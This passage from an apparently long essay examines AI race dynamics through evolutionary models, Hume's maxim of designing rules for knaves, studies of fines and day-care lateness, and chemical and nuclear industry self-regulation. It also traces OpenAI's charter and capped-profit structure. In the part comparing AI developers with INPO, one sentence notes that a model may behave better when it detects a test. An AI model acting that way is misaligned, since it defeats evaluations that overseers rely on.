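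Frontier AI meets these requirements poorly. It has only a few leading developers, so selection has little variety to act on and luck matters a great deal. The technology also changes quickly, and patient investors can keep an unprofitable firm in business. A lab with 20 billion dollars in reserve could spend 4 billion a year on extra caution for five years, even if it never earned the money back.

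Patient investors can fund hasty labs as easily as cautious ones. Like the breeders in Boudry and Friederich's argument, they select for the qualities they want, and labs with those qualities survive. If they want rapid growth, they can favour fast labs long before any firm goes bankrupt.

Policies can also spread without any firm failing. If one lab drops an expensive test and gains customers, others can copy it. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow ideas from one another far more freely than most organisms exchange genes, which makes the comparison with biology looser. Copying can still make an industry less careful, though it can also spread better practices.

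### Loyalty to one's own side

Competition between groups can encourage hostility as well as generosity. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes a 2007 model by Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles with two separate preferences. Altruists make personal sacrifices to benefit their own group. Parochial individuals avoid peaceful dealings with outsiders and provoke harmful conflicts. In the simulations, neither trait was likely to succeed alone. But groups with many people who had both traits tended to win wars, so the two could spread together.

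The theory is called parochial altruism, and its role in human history is uncertain. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions shared child-rearing and the search for food as rival explanations of human cooperation. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) presents as a hypothesis the idea that "in-group love" and "out-group hate" evolved together. The model shows that the two can evolve together, but not that everyone who loves their country hates others.

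Parochial altruism would remove one of the things that slow a race between nations. If engineers cared only about themselves, many would leave the hard work and personal risk to their colleagues. Patriots are more willing to accept low pay, long hours or danger, and these real sacrifices help their own country move faster in the race.

Hostility has a separate effect on safety, which Armstrong and colleagues' model can illustrate. Suppose the people in charge on both sides value their own side's victory at 100, the other's at 60 and a disaster at 0. Enmity is then 0.4, and a side that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.5. If they also care about their compatriots, who would die in a disaster, they might value a disaster at −100. Enmity then falls to 0.2, and the leading side chooses total safety. But if they also hate the other side and value its victory at −60, enmity rises to 0.8, and the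 leading side's safety drops to 0.25.

In this example, concern for compatriots makes the race safer on its own, but hostility more than cancels the benefit. A government that appeals to national loyalty to win support for its AI programme may therefore make restraint harder, even if everyone involved is willing to make sacrifices for others.

### Motives and outcomes

These theories do not imply that developers are selfish. Hendrycks and Friedman make claims about which systems and firms survive, and their arguments could hold even if every developer had good intentions. Hamilton's rule and the condition for reciprocity concern which behaviour spreads, not the helper's motives. Choi and Bowles do include motives in their model, but one of them is a willingness to make sacrifices for other people.

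Evidence from biology cannot show how decisive an advantage winning the AI race will bring, or what investors and regulators will reward. Biology also doesn't determine whom people see as part of their own group. Engineers at rival labs may feel closer to one another than to their own shareholders, and employees of competing companies have signed the same petition for a slowdown.

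## Hume's maxim that people with power be presumed self-interested

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume defended a maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who cares only about his private interest. Hume did not think most people were knaves, and admitted it was strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". His reason was that people will do things for their party that they would be ashamed to do for themselves.

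Hume gave two reasons for presuming that people with power are self-interested. First, honour restrains people who act alone, but members of a group can count on their own side's approval for whatever helps it, and they soon learn to ignore its opponents. Second, majority voting lets self-interested members override honest ones. If four of the seven directors of an AI company care only about its share price, they can outvote the other three, and the company acts as if all seven were selfish.

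Hume therefore advised checking, for each body that holds power, whether the rules make its separate interest agree with the public's. In his day the House of Commons controlled the nation's money and could have used that control to take every other power from the king. He thought it held back because the king had well-paid offices to give away, which gave many members a personal reason to side with him. Even with these offices, the king needed some help from the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

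Alexander Hamilton later took the maxim directly from Hume, and James Madison defended the proposed American constitution on similar grounds. In *Federalist 51* (1788), Madison wrote that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", meaning that officials in each branch of government needed both the legal power and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", he added, but the people who govern are not angels either, so a government has to control itself as well as the governed.

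### Planning for the worst

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave the maxim a modern defence in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). Their chapter *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, which Econlib has published online, compares a constitution to a contract to build a house. The customer looks for a builder with a good reputation and may be nearly sure the builder is honest. But the customer's lawyer still drafts the contract as if the builder were dishonest, because the contract is meant for the case where that turns out to be true.

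Their main argument is that selfish people do more harm than unselfish people do good. Suppose half of all monopolists restrict output to the most profitable level, while the other half produce as much as competing firms would. Suppose also that the loss to society grows with the square of the restriction, and that a profit-seeking monopolist causes a loss of 100. The average loss is then 50, but a monopolist who restricted output by the average amount, half as much as a profit-seeker, would cause a loss of only 25. To estimate the total loss correctly from a single imaginary monopolist, a planner has to assume one who restricts output about 71 per cent as much as a profit-seeker, which is worse than the average behaviour.

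The same arithmetic may apply to AI. If harm grows with the square of the number of precautions a developer skips, and nine developers skip one each while a tenth skips ten, the tenth causes 100 of the 109 units of harm. Nobody has shown that the danger from AI grows this way. If every skipped precaution added the same amount of harm, the tenth developer would cause 10 of the 19 units, and an estimate based on the average developer would give the right total.

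Brennan and Buchanan also argue that a few selfish people can make the rest behave selfishly in self-defence. In their example, two people face a prisoner's dilemma, but each values a dollar that goes to the other at ten cents. This slight altruism turns it into an assurance game, and each will cooperate only if at least 90 per cent of the people they might meet would do the same. Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups, because one defector among ten partners may wipe out the gains from cooperating. If each of the ten is 90 per cent likely to cooperate, the chance that all of them will is only 35 per cent.

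### Who controls the regulator?

Many proposals for slowing AI development give new powers to a government agency. Brennan and Buchanan object to analysts who assume that companies pursue profit but governments serve the public. An analyst who changes the assumed motives along with the institution cannot tell which change produced the better result. Someone who expects a lab to cut corners for money should therefore also ask what a regulator might gain by letting it, such as a well-paid job at the lab later. A government might also overlook the risks of a national AI project because it wants the military advantage.

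Power may also attract people who would abuse it. Brennan and Buchanan reason that if a government auctioned a monopoly, the highest bidder would probably be whoever meant to exploit it most. Likewise, people who badly want to control others will compete hardest for public office. An agency that could stop any AI project in the country would be a valuable prize for such people, even if its founders meant well.

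Rules that restrain bad officials also restrain good ones. Brennan and Buchanan concede that a proposed constitutional amendment requiring the US government to balance its budget might have stopped far-sighted politicians from stabilising the economy. A strict limit on a regulator's discretion could similarly prevent a quick response to an unexpected danger. Assuming the worst about officials favours the strict limit, so the assumption needs some evidence to support it.

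### A fine for late parents

Another objection is that rules designed for knaves can make people act like knaves. The best-known evidence is a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay whenever a parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for being more than ten minutes late, and dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had a fine.

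| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is that before the fine, parents felt they should not take advantage of a generous teacher, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. The service was also cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

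But Gneezy and Rustichini give another explanation, in which no one's conscience changes. The contract specified no penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. When the centre announced a small fine, they learned that the centre was probably lenient. On this account the parents were selfish all along, and the mistake was to replace a vague but serious threat with a mild one. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation, and they accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

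Other studies differ on how often fines backfire. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and again found more lateness under the fine, with a further rise after its removal. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2020) instead described the situation to people in an online survey. Respondents expected to be late less often under a fine and to return to their earlier behaviour once it ended. The survey also found no sign that the fine changed their moral view of lateness. However, what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what the parents in Haifa did.

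### When good will gives way

*Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"* (Bowles 2008), a review in *Science*, covers 41 experiments on how incentives and moral motives interact. In most of them, incentives affected people's moral motives, whereas economists had usually assumed that the two work independently, so that a fine leaves people's conscience as it was. Incentives may lead people to think selfishness is appropriate, or make them feel controlled. They also reveal what the person who imposes them thinks of others, and experience with them can change people's motives for a long time.

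In one of these experiments, villagers in rural Colombia who depended on a forest for their living played a game about sharing such a resource. At first they took more than was best for the group, but much less than selfish players would have taken. Members of some groups could then talk to each other, but not make binding promises, and they took less than before. Other groups faced inspections and a fine that was too small to stop a selfish player from taking too much. These groups held back for two rounds, but by the last three they were acting almost entirely selfishly. They gave up only a fifth as much income for the forest as the groups that talked.

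A small fine could do the same to an AI lab. In the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, a lab gained 1 by releasing immediately if its rival delayed. Suppose its managers' scruples count for 1.5, so it waits. A fine of 0.5 would cut the gain to 0.5, but if the managers came to see the fine as the price of a hasty release, their scruples would no longer hold them back. The fine alone would then have to exceed the full gain of 1 to stop the lab.

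The evidence concerns individuals, many of them playing for modest sums. Large companies already treat many fines as a cost of doing business, so they may have less good will to lose. But individual engineers decide whether to report a worrying test result, and they might become less willing to do so if the company's lawyers took over all safety questions.

### Penalties that people accept

How people react to a penalty depends partly on what they think it is for. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach that Bowles describes, an investor gave money to another player, who could send some back. The investor could ask for a specific amount and threaten a fine if the other player returned less. The threat reduced the amount returned by 8 per cent when the request would have divided the gains equally, and by 38 per cent when the investor asked for most of the gains.

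Punishment can strengthen cooperation when the people imposing it have nothing to gain, as in Fehr and Gächter's public goods games. Bowles also reports that students at Hokkaido University in Japan contributed more after learning that others would be punished for not cooperating, although their own incentives had not changed. They seem to have wanted to cooperate without being exploited. A lab that would slow down if its rivals did is in the same position, and it might welcome a penalty that applied to all of them.

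The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine had more success than the Haifa centres when it began charging parents for late pick-ups in 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report that late pick-ups at its 32 children's centres fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents on the design and justified the charge by citing the burden on staff rather than the cost. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude a child. Because the town combined these measures, nobody can tell whether parents responded to the charge's fairness or its severity.

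Bowles proposes extending Hume's maxim so that good rules would both direct selfish motives towards public ends and encourage public-spirited motives. For AI, this is a reason to explain a penalty by describing the danger to the public, and to apply it equally to every developer. The penalty would still have to be large enough to deter a company that did not care about the explanation.

### Five well-meaning developers

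Even developers with no selfish motives can need rules. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the "unilateralist's curse", a problem that arises when several people all want what is best for everyone and each can take some risky step alone. Each person judges the step's value separately and sometimes makes mistakes. If the step is harmful, one person who wrongly thinks it beneficial is enough to cause the harm, so the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

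Suppose five developers are each considering whether to release the design of a powerful model. The release would in fact be dangerous, and each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that a given developer judges correctly is 0.9, so the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. That leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them releases the design. In general, with *N* developers and an error rate of *p*, the chance is

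1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table compares this with a majority vote that binds everyone.

| Number of developers | Chance of a mistaken release if each decides alone | Chance if the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would be 10 per cent with or without a vote.

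Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues because he wanted to protect people, but according to Bostrom et al. this set off the British atomic bomb project, and so helped to start what he had feared. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

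Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or defer to a group decision. They recognise that it is hard to say who should vote. If only those able to take the step can vote, the group excludes the public and anyone who never developed the ability because they thought it too dangerous. In AI, this would exclude researchers who refused to build frontier systems. National laws would not solve the problem either, because the most optimistic country could still go ahead.

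The curse can also block good decisions. If an agreement to slow down needs all five developers to sign, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the agreement has a 41 per cent chance of failing.

Deferring to the group would sometimes have been a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without general consent usually does good. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. A rule against releasing dangerous models without the group's agreement need not stop an employee from warning the public about one.

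### What the maxim can predict

Hume's maxim is a poor forecast of how people behave. Most of the students in the Zurich public goods game were willing to contribute, and the five developers in the last example would do harm without being selfish. Brennan and Buchanan call the purely selfish person a "useful fiction", and say that how much effort to spend on rules that guard against selfishness depends on how common it is.

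The maxim is better suited to testing a set of rules. A planner can ask whether the rules would still protect the public if a developer wanted to cheat or the regulator wanted to allow it. A promise to test models carefully fails this test unless someone outside the company can check it, and an inspector whose career depends on the company needs checking too.

Whether a particular safeguard is worth having still depends on how often it would prevent harm, how great that harm would be, and how much the safeguard costs. Suppose that one developer in ten would cheat if not inspected, causing harm of 100, and that an inspection costs 5 and always prevents the harm. Inspecting every developer prevents an average harm of 10 per developer, twice the cost, even though nine in ten would have behaved well anyway. If only one in 25 would cheat, inspections prevent an average harm of 4 per developer,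 which is less than they cost.

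## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Companies sometimes write their own safety rules without waiting for a government to do it. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each tried this after a disaster at one company damaged public trust in the whole industry. Chemical companies each judged their own progress, while nuclear companies inspected one another.

### Olson and Ostrom on collective action

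The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups usually provide too little of anything that benefits all their members, because each member benefits whether or not they contribute. He expected exceptions in small groups and in groups that can reward members who contribute or punish those who don't.

Suppose a safety programme would cost one company 10 and would be worth 100 to the whole industry, with each company gaining in proportion to its size. One of 1,000 equal companies would gain 0.1, and one of 20 would gain 5, so neither would pay for the programme alone. A company with 15 per cent of the industry would gain 15, so it would pay even if no other company did. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), give DuPont as an example of a chemical company with that much at stake in its industry's reputation.

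In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. Some had managed these resources for centuries without a government or a private owner in charge. Cooperation lasted where users could monitor each other and where penalties started small and rose for repeated or serious offences.

Olson's theory suggests that an industry of many companies will fail to regulate itself unless it can punish free riders. Ostrom's findings give more reason for hope, but they also suggest that self-regulation needs monitoring and penalties, and the chemical industry began regulating itself with little of either.

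### Chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. According to industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so an accident at one company could hurt the others, however careful they were.

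In 1989 the main American chemical trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme developed by Canadian companies, for all its members. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but King and Lenox note that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for breaking the codes.

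Outsiders had trouble finding out what members were doing. In 1992, campaigners called 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public, and only about one facility in ten answered them all (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care reduced their toxic emissions faster than other companies. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but these firms were large and owned about a third of the facilities. Federal law required facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each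 facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

King and Lenox found no sign that members improved faster, and in some analyses members improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that method relied only on data from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join.

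The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. But after the programme began, non-members started improving faster while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

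Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. In an early draft, they objected that King and Lenox had not properly accounted for companies' reasons for joining. For example, if companies that found it hard to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for this, and their result was worse for the programme. Membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline.

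The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), reached the opposite conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. They estimate that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. The higher estimate is a 69 per cent reduction. One possible explanation for the contrast is that even a company that cares only about itself has more reason to prevent an explosion, which destroys its own equipment and injures its own staff, than routine pollution, which mostly harms its neighbours.

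Responsible Care may also have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that accidents at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the companies began to regulate themselves. Members could therefore benefit even if they made no effort to pollute less. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who lose their own catch if they overfish. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly through its reputation, so a trade association can help its members by improving their image without reducing pollution.

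### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association decided that outsiders would have to certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his study with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

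Later studies give little support to that optimism. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach with 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

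In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues suggest that certification made no difference to accidents because preventing them was already in each company's interest. They also found that members no longer had significantly fewer accidents than other companies between 1995 and 2010. The early advantage may have disappeared because the rest of the industry caught up.

Self-interest also cannot explain why emissions did not fall. A more likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices, and a company can document its procedures well and follow them without polluting any less. The White House accord also provides for audits of AI companies, and the value of those audits will depend on what the auditors measure and what happens to a company that fails.

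### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal rules. That December the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also acted out of self-interest, hoping to avoid tighter federal regulation, according to the consultancy StoneTurn (2011), which draws on Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Rees writes that the industry united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

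The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At that time 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site every two years. Each team had about 20 members, of whom a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and at least a week writing its report. INPO paid its experts as much as the industry did, which government agencies often cannot afford.

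INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the result to the others on the spot. The commission quotes a chief executive as saying that this made the industry's leaders concentrate on whichever company was doing badly. Competitors also offered to lend staff to weak plants.

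Bad grades also cost money. The companies insured their plants through an insurer they owned together, which charged less for plants with good INPO grades. No company had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have risked losing its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, could order a plant to close. INPO met with the agency four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

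INPO and the NRC showed their combined power at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate, so it sent more inspectors and wrote letters of complaint. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO called the owner's restart plan seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

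This system closely resembled what Ostrom had found in lasting communities. The companies monitored each other, and penalties could rise from embarrassment to higher insurance costs, extra inspections and finally closure. However, a government agency held the power to order closure.

The public saw much less than the chief executives did. INPO kept its grades secret, arguing that plant staff would otherwise speak less openly to inspectors. In 1985 a review commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best and worst plants. According to StoneTurn, this was the only recommendation in the review that the industry rejected. In 1993 INPO won a nine-year legal dispute with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader over access to its reports.

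### How much credit INPO deserves

Nuclear plants improved greatly after 1980. In testimony reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's head, James Ellis, said that reactors shut down automatically about seven times a year on average in the 1980s, but that by 2010 a typical reactor had no such shutdowns in a year. Workers' routine exposure to radiation had also fallen to a sixth of its former level.

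INPO was one of several causes. The American Nuclear Society describes how the NRC became much more intrusive after Three Mile Island and began to examine how companies managed their staff, having previously held that it should regulate plants rather than people. Plant owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor produces no electricity to sell. Reactors produced about 63 per cent of their maximum possible output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2010.

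Researchers cannot easily separate these causes because every nuclear power company belonged to INPO, leaving no non-members to compare with members. King and Lenox could make that comparison for Responsible Care because most chemical firms stayed out of it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that it is impossible in an industry where almost all firms join at the same time.

Neither INPO nor the NRC prevented a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, discovered in 2002, had left a layer only a quarter of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. Lochbaum (2017), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writes that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

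Just before the discovery, the NRC had put Davis-Besse in its top safety category. StoneTurn doubts that unplanned shutdowns are still a useful warning sign, because by about 2010 the average reactor had only one every three years. An industry can agree on a measure of safety and improve its results until they no longer show which plants are dangerous.

### Reactors in a competitive market

For decades, most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities whose prices the government regulated. Starting in the late 1990s, independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets took over about half of the country's reactors. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to cut costs. Federal law also limited the owners' liability for accidents, so much of the harm would have fallen on others.

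Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at reactors that had been sold with changes over the same period at reactors that had not. This removes the effect of anything that improved all reactors equally, such as better training across the industry. Several measures of safety improved after the sales, and the reactors produced more electricity.

In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, an article for general readers, Hausman explains that plant managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at 40 dollars per megawatt-hour loses 960,000 dollars in sales every day it stands idle. A regulated utility had less to lose because it could usually recover much of its costs through the prices it charged customers.

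The improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors in the data and method. The estimated effect of deregulation on emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. But Lei and Tsai did not find that competition had made reactors less safe, so there is still no support for the fear that it would.

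Hausman's study gives no reason to expect the same result in a race between AI developers without a regulator like the NRC, which supervised the plants before and after they were sold. Competition gave plant owners a reason to prevent common faults that stopped production, but an AI company can keep selling a model with a dangerous fault that customers do not notice. The owners also competed to sell electricity from existing plants and gained nothing by being first.

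### Applying the four tests

Self-regulation cost both industries money, but it also earned or saved some of it back. The nuclear industry's INPO had a budget of $99 million in 2010, and in its early years it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems. But reliable plants also sold more electricity. In the chemical industry, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the accidents Responsible Care prevented saved at least $180 million a year. Members of Responsible Care did no better than other firms on pollution, where improvements would mainly have benefited people outside the companies.

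Chemical companies joined their industry's self-regulation program more freely than nuclear companies did. They joined under public pressure, but they could leave the trade association and stay in business. No law made nuclear companies join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but a company that refused would have had trouble getting insurance, so the nuclear companies' participation is weak evidence of public spirit.

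Responsible Care is partial evidence that companies will restrain themselves when their rivals do not, because it kept its members although most of the industry never joined. However, its codes demanded so little on pollution that non-members gained hardly any advantage over members. INPO provides no evidence on this question because its members' competitors in nuclear power all belonged to it too.

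Outsiders could check the chemical industry's emissions only because a law required companies to report them. INPO let its members, their insurer and the regulator, but not the public, see how safe each plant was. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result.

### What AI developers share with the two industries

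AI developers resemble the nuclear companies in number and the chemical companies in the variety of what they make. The table lists the main similarities and differences.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could one firm's accident hurt the others? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of firms | About 1,500 | 26 in 2010 | A few leading developers |
| Agreed measures of safety | Toxic emissions and accidents | Unplanned shutdowns and radiation exposure | None |
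| Technology | Varied | Nearly identical | Fast-changing and partly secret |
| Main penalty for a careless member | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | Higher insurance costs or closure | Mostly damage to its reputation |

According to Olson's theory, cooperation should be easier because there are few leading AI developers. These developers also share the nuclear companies' fear that an accident at one firm could bring stricter rules for everyone. But the chemical and nuclear industries both organised themselves only after a disaster, and AI has not had one on the scale of Bhopal.

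A slide presentation by Ellis, given after he left INPO, lists other advantages nuclear companies had. They served different regions and competed less than firms in most industries, their reactors were essentially identical, and they had no trade secrets to protect. An engineer from one company could therefore inspect another's plant without taking away any of its business. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn how to build a better model. American power companies also had no foreign rivals that could overtake them while they repaired a reactor, whereas AI developers would need an agreement between states to get the same assurance.

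AI developers could measure some failures, such as how often a model helps a user commit a crime. But developers have not agreed which failures matter most or how to test for them, and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Without an agreed measure, a body like INPO could not give developers grades that they all accepted, and an insurer would not know which developers to charge more.

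No American agency supervises AI developers as the NRC supervises reactors, with safety licences, inspectors based at each site and the legal power to shut a plant down. An embedded evaluator from an independent organisation could do some of what INPO's inspectors do without passing secrets to a rival. But INPO's inspectors reported problems at Peach Bottom for more than two years, and the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut down.

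## OpenAI, from non-profit charter to training pauses

In the nuclear industry, a federal agency had the power to close a dangerous plant. OpenAI's founders tried to build a similar power into the organisation. In 2015 they set it up as a non-profit, without shareholders, to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI has since changed its legal form twice, and each change affected who could put that purpose ahead of profit.

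### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations, and its founders announced that it would do research without needing to earn a return for investors. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), they worried about what might happen if one person or one for-profit company controlled advanced AI. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million over several years.

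Competition began to reshape OpenAI years before it had a popular product. By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 300 times what Musk had given.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", the kind of duty a trustee owes to a beneficiary. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

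In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a binding promise of this kind from the runner-up would benefit both teams. But OpenAI did not bind itself. It left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and named nobody else to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious or how close it was to AGI. The promise also applies only when a rival is clearly ahead, so it does not cover close races, which are the most dangerous ones in the model.

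The charter contains a second commitment that is in tension with the first. OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence on how AI affects society. That may well be true, but a lab that must stay ahead to do good will find it hard to decide to give way.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles*, a new statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Euronews (2026) compared it with the charter and found no mention of stepping aside. Altman (2026) instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This describes a joint stop, whereas OpenAI had promised in the charter to stop alone. Altman also promised openness about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but did not explain why the statement leaves out stepping aside.

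### Capped profits

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, under the control of the non-profit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI explained that without a cap it might try to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

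A cap that high affects only extreme outcomes. An investor hoping for 20 times the original stake had as much reason to hurry as before. But the builder of the first AGI might earn far more than 100 times its investment, and in that case the cap would have lowered what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

The board could overrule the investors. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. Microsoft had also agreed to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to the programmer Willison (2026). That clause appears to have ended on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published the new principles.

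OpenAI wrote in 2019 that selling a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but that this would mean "changing our focus". Three years later it released ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time, has said that the board learned of the release from Twitter. If so, the directors had no chance to use their legal power to stop the product before its release.

### Five days in November 2023

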